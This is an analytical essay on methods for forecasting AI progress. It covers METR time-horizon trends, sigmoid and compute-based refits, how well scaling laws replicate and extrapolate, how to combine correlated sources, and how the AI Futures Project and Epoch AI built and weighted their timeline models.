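Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed that the trend is exponential. They took METR's original horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. They estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

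A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Leading models had horizons of a little under two hours at that point, so the fit implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the sample, and METR estimated its horizon at 4.8 hours on the same tasks, though that estimate was too uncertain to refute the implied ceiling. Opus 4.6 came out in the month the paper appeared, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

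Ge and colleagues put more effort into a second model, which multiplies two sigmoids. One represents the ability of the basic language model, and the other represents reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning took over as basic ability levelled off, and the apparent exponential growth would end unless another breakthrough arrived.

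This forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month line until about July 2026, when the line was at five or six hours, and then flattened. Each of the two factors can at most double after its inflection point, so the horizon could never have exceeded about 24 hours, well short of a work week. Even allowing for the change of tasks, the second model predicted poorly within a few months of diverging from the exponential.

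The paper's statistical comparison is also weaker than it looks. The simple sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues calculated both errors in raw horizon time, where the few longest horizons dominate, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

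They were right on that narrower point. METR rejects sigmoids because the early part of one looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, data ending in November 2025 could not have ruled out a ceiling just ahead. A year of new models did rule it out. A different argument for a slowdown is still open. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. November's growth rate of 10x a year shows no sign of this yet.

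### If the trend depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues accept the exponential but tie it to compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, their model reduces to one equation:

growth of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here e is the exponent relating the horizon to training compute when algorithms stay the same, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute. They estimate e at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. The product e × (1 + r) is then about 0.9, which fits their observation that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate.

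The forecast itself needs neither number. If the product is constant, past data reveal it:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

To estimate past compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used tax filings and Epoch AI's figures to reconstruct OpenAI's research spending from 2018 to 2025, then converted dollars into FLOP. The conversion required some guesswork about which chips OpenAI had used and at what prices. For future growth, they used OpenAI's reported spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the final year's pace would continue.

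The projected delay to a one-month horizon is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon lags behind the 50% one, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. In a version of the model where e declines as compute grows, as the levelling-off in the data might suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

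AI models seem to have reached a one-week time horizon in 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from the 56 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, they would have reached it around the start of 2028. This is strong evidence against the version with a declining exponent, but weaker evidence about the main version, whose slowdown has not begun.

The exponent also converts METR's trend into the units of the earlier forecasts. Going from 5 hours to 167 takes 3.4 OOM of effective compute. If physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, that takes 2.9 years, close to the 2.7 years of the seven-month trend. The faster fits are harder to reconcile with those inputs:

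| Doubling time | Effective compute per year | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 17x | 3.4x |
| 131 days | 71x | 14x |
| 89 days | 530x | 105x |

The middle row is near Ho's guess of 10x a year. The last row would need algorithmic progress at the extreme end of Scher's range. Alternatively, the exponent may be larger for recent models. Whitfill and colleagues measured it on two model families from before reasoning training became common. With a higher exponent, each unit of effective compute would now increase task length more.

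Their most questionable assumption is that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour doesn't. They also tested a version in which human researchers contribute and their number grows 1.6x a year, and found that halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result would be very different if AI systems did a large part of the research, because that labour can grow far faster than a company's staff.

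METR has found signs of this at Anthropic, where it examined internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3x to 3x). It is confident that faster compute growth is not the cause and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, horizon growth can speed up while compute growth stays the same, which the equation rules out. METR adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check.

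The estimate has already changed forecasts more than the refit did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason. Anthropic, which had the right to censor confidential material in that report, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

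## Replication, alternative fits and tests outside the fitted range

Most published trends are easier to check than METR's estimate for Anthropic, which relied on the company's internal data. A forecaster can repeat the work, fit other formulas to the same data, or test how well the original fit predicts results that weren't used to produce it. Some checks aren't worth running, though, because no plausible result would move the forecast date much.

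### Three grades of replication

The simplest replication reanalyses the paper's own data. It catches mistakes in the calculation, such as the Chinchilla fit stopping too early, which Besiroglu and colleagues found, but not mistakes in the data. It can also miss a poor method by repeating it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* takes data points from a published figure for Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. Fitting a parabola at each compute budget, as Meta did, gives an exponent of 0.537 for training tokens, which matches Meta's figure to three decimal places. But the parabolas overestimate the best number of tokens for the largest Llama 3 model by about 60% compared with a fit of the full loss formula to the same points. The two methods nearly agree once the analysis drops budgets where the tested models lay too far to one side of the optimum or their losses barely formed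 a curve.

Rerunning an experiment takes more work than refitting its data, but it catches more problems. Porian and colleagues had to train new models to trace Kaplan's exponent to its causes. A failed rerun is harder to interpret because the rerun itself may be flawed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 to 34 million parameters with random hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, the best losses followed no visible scaling law. With 16 combinations the law was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. A team that tried only a few combinations could easily have concluded that there was no scaling law.

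Researchers can't rerun a trend over calendar time. They can re-estimate the compute behind each system in OpenAI's 2018 chart, but new evidence has to come from systems that the chart left out or that came later. Sevilla and colleagues used both kinds of system.

Only a replication that measures the same quantity on new data tests whether the original sample was representative. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared two studies that trained models on several of the same text collections and shared ten test tasks. At least three of the ten tasks showed different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no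 questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

If a trend doesn't match new data, that doesn't show the original measurement was wrong. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months may be about right for image classifiers, even though it was too long for language models.

### What papers report, and what the choices change

Other teams can repeat a study only if it describes its methods. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 40 described how the models were trained, 28 described how the curve was fitted, 19 included analysis code, and 17 provided their scores or trained models. For the other 34, anyone reanalysing the data has to ask for it or read it off a figure. Most of the papers reported no meaningful validation of their law. Among those that gave the number of data points,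 most had fewer than 50.

Li and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to the recovered Chinchilla data, Porian's runs and their own models, changing one choice at a time. Every change had some effect. When they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum for large budgets was below 18 tokens per parameter, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it was above 22.

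The result of refitting the Chinchilla data also depended on where the search started. A fitting program that started from DeepMind's published constants returned nearly the same law, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A reanalysis that starts from the published constants may therefore confirm them even when a better fit exists.

Such choices can change an exponent a lot, as Porian's corrections did, but not every choice matters that much. *Small-Scale Experiments* counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time, although the counting method had made a large difference in Porian's work. This is probably because the newer study judged each law by how well it predicted the loss, which is less sensitive to such details than the best model size is.

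### Formulas that agree on the data

Good data still leave the choice of formula open. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba that they trained by reinforcement learning. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and another added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two formulas to the test scores up to step 200 of training:

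log-linear: R = R₀ + b · ln(C/C_ref)

log-sigmoid: R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score, R₀ the score before reinforcement learning, and C the compute used, measured in GPU-hours or training steps. In the log-linear formula, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points without limit. The log-sigmoid formula gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at A and is halfway from R₀ to A when C equals C_mid. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

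The next table uses their step-based constants for the run with coding problems and AIME 2025, a hard math contest for American high-school students. For the log-linear formula, b is 0.0684 and C_ref is 14.3 steps. For the log-sigmoid, A is 0.362, B is 1.40 and C_mid is 74.2 steps. R₀ is 0.140 in both formulas.

| Training step | Log-linear score | Log-sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.6% | 22.1% |
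| 100 | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| 200 (end of fitted range) | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| 350 | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| 2,000 | 47.8% | 36.0% |

From step 25 to step 200, the log-linear and log-sigmoid curves differ by at most half a percentage point. The log-linear formula explains 99.0% of the variance and the log-sigmoid 98.3%, so a forecaster choosing by fit would slightly prefer the log-linear. It predicts a score of 40% at about step 640, whereas the log-sigmoid never reaches 40%.

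Cheng and colleagues continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. In the run with coding problems, progress slowed, and the log-sigmoid predicted the later scores better than the log-linear formula did on AIME, on two other tests and on average. In the mathematics-only run, the log-linear formula was closer. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

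The two formulas agree so well because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic compute axis. In a simplified model of the training process, Cheng and colleagues prove that the error of either formula shrinks at least as fast as the square of the stretch of progress it covers, so halving that stretch cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. Both formulas therefore fit very well in experiments that cover only a short stretch.

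A curve's fitted constants can be unstable even when the curve fits the data. The ceiling, or highest achievable score, shouldn't depend on the unit used to count compute. But on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the log-sigmoid's ceiling for the run with coding problems is 48.5% if compute is counted in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is counted in training steps.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* when they predicted test scores directly from training compute. A power law with a bend explained 99.3% of the variance in the fitted runs, compared with 98.6% for a simple power law, but its average error on larger runs was higher, at 2.7% compared with 2.0%. Across 12 tests, each formula predicted better on six.

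Fitting several formulas to the same data shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of formula, but not which formula is right. It also can't reveal flaws in the data. For example, METR's dozen alternative curves all used the same tasks and the same human completion times.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

The most direct way to choose between formulas is to fit them to small models and score their predictions for larger ones. A forecaster can test a calendar trend the same way, by fitting it to the early years and predicting the later ones.

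Scaling laws often predict loss accurately outside the fitted range. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models trained on particle-physics data and predicts the loss of five later models, which used up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

For language models, the choice of formula clearly affects how accurate the predictions are. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports an average error of 0.50% for its own formula and 2.68% for Chinchilla's, on test runs that include a model more than ten times larger than any in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) reports an error of 0.60% for another new formula on 112 high-compute runs, about a quarter of the error from Chinchilla's formula. These comparisons may slightly favor the new formulas, because both papers and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) score their formulas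 on runs from the same collection, so each later team could see what had already worked on it.

A small percentage error in predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible and only the rest responds to compute. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training has a loss of about 1.98, of which 0.16 is reducible. If the actual loss is 0.5% higher than predicted, making up the difference takes 1.4 times as much compute, or under three months of growth at 5x a year. If it is 2.7% higher, that takes about 5 times as much compute, or a year of growth. Once developers have removed nine tenths of that reducible loss, making up a 0.5% error takes 13 times as much compute, or 1.6 years of growth.

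Scores on practical tasks are harder to predict. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times the fitted compute and were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, but by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error on 66 tasks of 3.6 points for standard S-shaped laws and 2.0 points for a neural network trained to extrapolate such curves.

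These averages don't show how many tasks have no usable trend. Of the 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined, only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or were mostly noise. Krajewski and colleagues did better partly because they chose 12 popular tests and left out scores close to random guessing when fitting the simple power law. They also predicted accuracy directly from compute. When they predicted a loss first and then converted it into accuracy, the average error rose from 2.0% to more than 6%. Forecasts that predict loss from compute and then ability from loss use the same two steps.

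### How error grows with distance

The effect of a small error in the data grows as a fitted line is extended. Suppose a team fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to the reducible loss of models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 million parameters, and the largest model's loss is measured 1% too high. The fitted line is then 0.7% too high at 32 million parameters, 1.6% too high at 256 million and 3.7% too high at 33 billion. The same error in the 16-million model, which is nearer the middle of the range, would make the line only 1.4% too high at 33 billion.

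This is the simplest case, because a real fit also has to estimate the irreducible loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast range widen with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated, and that uncertainty about the irreducible loss widens it further. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports both effects in several estimates of one law, each fitted to a separate sample of 128 runs per model size. The estimates agreed near the data and predicted well across about one order of magnitude in model size, but diverged further out because each had a different irreducible loss.

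Assumptions about the floor can reverse a conclusion. The team compared two transformer designs with the normalisation step in different places. If each design had its own floor, the one that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other, but if both had the same floor, it never would. The fits predicted the results of the largest models in the experiment about equally well under either assumption.

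In the simulations in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, choosing test models that were off-centre by the same factor at every compute budget gave a constant percentage error in the estimated optimal number of tokens, however far the trend was extrapolated. When the offset changed with the budget, the exponent was also wrong, so the error grew as the trend was extrapolated further.

A test on larger runs therefore supports a forecast only up to about the distance tested. The studies above tested predictions at 2 to 113 times the fitted compute, or 0.3 to 2.1 OOM. OpenAI went further with GPT-4, predicting its performance on coding problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute, as Krajewski and colleagues note. Epoch's Direct Approach extrapolates at least three times as far in OOM. A successful test also can't rule out a later bend in the curve, or a change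 in training methods that puts new models on a different curve.

### Whether a refit would move the date

Before running any of these checks, a forecaster can work out whether the result could matter. They can calculate one date from the lowest plausible value of an input and another from the highest, using the formula gap divided by speed. If the two dates are close together, the check can wait.

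The 6 OOM gap closes in 5.1 years if compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, for a combined 15x. The table changes one input at a time. Its last row replaces the 6 OOM gap with the compute needed to cut the reducible loss tenfold, which is 5.6 or 6.5 OOM depending on the exponent.

| Input | Range | Wait in years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 4–6x a year | 4.8–5.6 | 0.8 |
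| Algorithmic progress | 2–50x a year | 2.5–6.0 | 3.5 |
| Compute requirement | 1 OOM either way | 4.3–6.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponent for reducible loss | 0.154–0.178 | 4.8–5.5 | 0.7 |

To move this date by a year, a refit would have to lower compute growth to 3.2x a year or raise it to 9.7x. Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x lies between those values, so another study of the compute trend would probably change the date little. For algorithmic progress, the thresholds are 1.9x and 5.8x, and Ho's range extends far beyond the upper one. Checking whether algorithms improve faster than 5.8x a year would be a much better use of the effort.

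The range should cover the results of different reasonable fits, not just one printed interval. In this example, Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 trend for all systems gives a wait of 5.4 years, and their trend for large-scale systems gives 7.2 years, so the compute trend deserved more checking at that time.

Some large errors barely change a forecast date. The 60% overestimate of Llama 3's optimal number of training tokens wastes 6.5% of the training compute, which equals about nine days of growth at 15x a year. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a training method with a better exponent cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, or two months of growth at the same rate, and by a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, or a little over four months. The two ends of Gundlach and colleagues' anchored sensitivity test give dates only 0.9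 years apart.

The compute requirement can matter more than any of these exponents, and it is much harder to check. Davidson's values, for example, are judgements about a system nobody had built, so there is no dataset to reanalyse or experiment to rerun.

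## Combining several trend sources

A forecaster who can't check a paper directly can look for another one that estimates the same quantity. How much the second paper helps depends on how much estimates usually differ between papers on the subject and whether those papers contain the same errors.

### What a second source adds

Statisticians describe disagreement between papers with a random-effects model, in which each paper's estimate is the true value plus two errors. The first has standard deviation s, the standard error the paper reports. The second, called between-study variation, has standard deviation τ and comes from differences in data, definitions and methods that s does not include. The variance of one estimate is s² + τ², so a combined estimate weights each paper in proportion to 1/(s² + τ²).

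Suppose a paper finds that effective compute grows 1 OOM a year, with a standard error of s = 0.05, and that papers on the subject typically differ by τ = 0.2. The full uncertainty in its estimate is √(0.05² + 0.2²), or about 0.21, roughly four times the reported figure. For a gap of 6 OOM, one standard error either way gives a wait of 5.7 to 6.3 years using the reported uncertainty and 5.0 to 7.6 years using the full uncertainty. More data of the same kind would hardly help, since the uncertainty would still be 0.20 if s fell to zero. Adding a second, independent paper of the same quality would lower it from 0.21 to about 0.15.

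Accounting for between-study variation also makes the weights more equal. If a second paper has s = 0.15, weighting by 1/s² gives the first paper nine times as much weight. Weighting by 1/(s² + τ²) with τ = 0.2 gives it only about 1.5 times as much. A narrow interval is therefore a weak reason to prefer one paper when the papers' estimates differ by more than their intervals can explain.

A forecaster can't estimate τ from a single paper and has to borrow a value from similar subjects. An estimate from several papers is still rough. Patel and Han, Gundlach and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues measured rates of algorithmic progress whose standard deviation is 0.12 OOM a year. Adding Ho's later guess of 10x a year and Scher's of 20x raises the standard deviation to 0.48.

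### Sources that share errors

These formulas assume that the papers err independently. If k sources each have standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

The average is then as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent sources:

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 sources are worth | Limit for any number |
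|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, a forecaster could collect a hundred sources and still know less than two independent ones would reveal.

Correlated sources also look more reliable than they are. Their estimates scatter around one another with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), or 0.63σ at ρ = 0.6, because shared errors add nothing to the scatter. A forecaster who estimates τ from that scatter will get too small a value. Too few long-range AI forecasts have resolved to measure ρ well, so the practical substitute is to trace which data and assumptions the sources share.

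### Averaging rates or dates

Suppose two papers put growth at 0.5 and 1.0 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and the gap is 6 OOM. The papers imply waits of 12 and 6 years, which average 9. But their average rate is 0.75 OOM a year, which implies a wait of 8 years. Averaging the yearly multiples, 3.2x and 10x, gives 6.6x and a wait of 7.3 years. These differences grow quickly as the papers disagree more. Rates of 0.25 and 1.25 OOM a year also average 0.75, which still implies 8 years, but the waits they imply average 14.4 years.

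If both papers estimate the same steady rate, the forecaster can reasonably average the rates in OOM a year and then calculate one date. If the rates describe different futures, such as one where spending on chips stalls and one where it doesn't, the forecaster should keep both dates and give each a probability. In the first example, that means some chance of arrival in 6 years and some chance in 12. The mean is 9 years, but neither paper supports that as the likely date.

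### One method becomes three

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project used METR's time-horizon trend to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August it moved from this single method to a weighted mixture of three, adding one based on the leading AI developer's revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Each method estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

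In the time-horizon method, the forecaster guesses what length of task an Automated Coder must handle, and the model finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length. The revenue method is similar, but the forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. To link revenue to effective compute, the group fitted revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score that it treats as rising in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 index points, and the group puts the index's rise at 15 points a year. It expects revenue growth to slow soon, so its median estimates of the current rate are 5–7x a year instead of the 10x that Anthropic had sustained.

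In the uplift method, the forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing, rather than entering a required capability level directly. The group's model then solves for the level that fits. The model already calculates how much coding labour people and AI agents supply together at each capability level, based on today's uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability at which AI can do all of them.

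A simplified version needs only one line of arithmetic. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1)/(uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. The full model implies a required uplift of 32x, but using that figure here would add only three and a half months. Today's uplift matters much more:

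| Uplift today | Basis | Wait if doubling takes 5 months | Wait if it takes 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | 33 months | 23 months |
| 1.7x | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 24 months | 17 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | 9 months |

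METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Without the 1.04x row, the wait at a 5-month doubling time still ranges from 13 to 33 months. The uplift method has a clearer target than the time-horizon method, but its starting point is much less certain.

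The growth rate is also based on little data. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The earlier survey figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from comparing different groups and different averages.

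The group accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown. This holds only if staff exaggerate the uplift's excess over 1 by a constant factor. If they overstated the whole uplift by 20% both times, the true excess rose from 0.04 to 2.3, which is nearly six doublings instead of 3.6.

Other evidence on uplift also comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output there, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His result supports Kokotajlo's 2x figure, but it isn't fully independent of the staff surveys, since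 both depend on data that Anthropic chose to collect and release.

### The weights and the dates

The AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight for two reasons. The uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to estimate than the corresponding revenue or task length, and uplift should grow more nearly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute than the time horizon does. The group acknowledges that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue. These are reasonable arguments for an order of preference, but they don't determine the percentages, which each forecaster set separately by judgement.

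A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post copied some of Kokotajlo's settings from the model's website. Uplift had 49.9% of the weight. By itself, it gave a median date of October 2027 for an Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. That median is about seven months earlier than the simplified formula's date. The full model includes AI speeding up research, and it calculates a median over many uncertain inputs instead of one date from median inputs.

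Revenue drew the most doubts from readers. One pointed out that a laboratory can sell more of its existing service without getting closer to AI that works without human coders. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down while capability rises. The group says its fit also ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. Another reader doubted that any speed-up of human programmers shows that a company could do without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so the speed-up should indicate how much is left.

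Overall, the change of method moved the median forecasts only slightly earlier than April's, which were mid 2028 for Kokotajlo and mid 2030 for Lifland. With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035.

### Did the methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave nearly the same answer, and took this as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, which protects against deliberate tuning. But one person with a settled view of AI progress made all the guesses, and the group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland also looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

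The methods also all use the same projected path of effective compute to turn the level they require into a date. A constant error in the path's growth rate would largely cancel, because the model uses the path both to convert past trends into compute and to convert the requirement back into a date, but an error about how growth will change does not cancel. Suppose the methods give waits of 14, 18 and 22 months at today's growth rate, but growth is then a quarter slower than the model expects. The waits become about 19, 24 and 29 months, so all three original dates were too early, even though the methods agree about as well as before.

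Halstead questions the path that all three methods share because nobody had updated its input data since December, and he had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure than those data implied. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, which moved the same forecasters' dates in the autumn, also concerns this path.

Kokotajlo found further agreement by comparing events with AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario. If events keep moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in mid 2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This comparison adds some new information because it grades predictions against events. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write the scenario, and one of the graded measures is AI's uplift to research, so the comparison overlaps with the uplift method.

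The agreement justifies a little more confidence. Averaging three independent estimates would cut the standard error of a single estimate by 42%, but the reduction falls to 14% at a correlation of 0.6 and 3% at 0.9. A weighted mixture doesn't include this reduction, because even if the three distributions agree perfectly, the mixture is as wide as each of them. Kokotajlo narrowed his final forecast slightly by judgement and moved it a month earlier. Halstead thought the model was already too confident and lowered his two probabilities to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

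### Three matching rates of algorithmic progress

Sources can also agree while measuring different things. For example, Steven Byrnes compares three similar halving times in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One comes from Ho and colleagues, one from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess that algorithms improve about 4x a year, and one from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3x a year. The three rates have a standard deviation of only 0.08 OOM a year. A forecaster who treated them as independent measurements of one rate would get 3.2x a year with a standard error of 0.05 OOM, which looks very precise.

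Byrnes attributes much of the eight-month figure to the transformer's growing advantage at scale. He suspects that Amodei's guess counts some progress twice. In one of his examples, a laboratory buys more chips, but problems connecting them cut utilisation from 60% to 40% of peak speed until its engineers restore it to 60%. Amodei might count the recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who tracks the number of chips and assumes steady utilisation has already included it in compute growth. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues concerns the price of running a model, not of training one.

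His own check shows how easily another source can seem to agree. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, a recent small model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving time of nine months. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Per year over 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.3x |
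| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.3x |
| Tuning software to the hardware | 2.5x | 1.1x |
| Better data | 8x | 1.3x |
| All four | 600x | 2.5x |

Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 1.9x a year and the halving time is almost 13 months. Byrnes presents the breakdown as a plausible guess and says that he has no experience training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it, so his criticism of Amodei's number is tentative. Even without that criticism, the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one is clear, and it is enough to rule out a simple average of the three rates. The random-effects formula would not reveal this problem, because it is based on the assumption that all the papers estimate the same thing.

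### Weighing whole models

Forecasters can combine complete timeline models as well as single growth rates. In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed five such models and asked eight of its staff how far they trusted each one:

| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% | after 2100 |
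| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% | 2064 |

Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed. The phase-transitions model uses the timing of past jumps in economic growth. The insights-based model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries. The last model estimates when computers could simulate a human brain in detail.

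Epoch combined these models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. It reasoned that because the models start from different assumptions, each model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right. This gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2089. Epoch also combined five judgement-based forecasts, from sources such as the prediction site Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety. It used a weighted geometric mean of the odds for these, because each forecaster had already considered many kinds of evidence. Their combined median was 2045.

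For the 2050 probability, the weights mattered more than the method of combining the models, although Epoch warned that the combined forecast was sensitive to both, and more so to the method. A simple average of the table's probabilities with the average weights gives 29%, slightly above the figure from Epoch's smoothed curves. The weights of the employee who trusted Bio Anchors most give 41%, and those of the employee who trusted it least give 16%. Keeping the average weights but pooling the odds, as Epoch did for the judgement-based forecasts, gives 24%.

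The sources also overlapped. Cotra's Bio Anchors model was in one group, and her personal forecast, which she derived from it, was in the other. Karnofsky's forecast drew on several of the models. A commenter on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a forum post of the review, wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. The commenter assumed that Metaculus users had already taken the other forecasts into account.

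In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues favour comparing several imperfect indicators over relying on one definitive measure, and think trends that converge deserve more confidence. But they advise decision-makers against treating every forecast as a data point to average. They suggest asking which view of technological change produced each one, such as the belief that larger versions of current systems will be enough or that AI needs new ideas. An average would hide the disagreement between these views and the evidence that might settle it.

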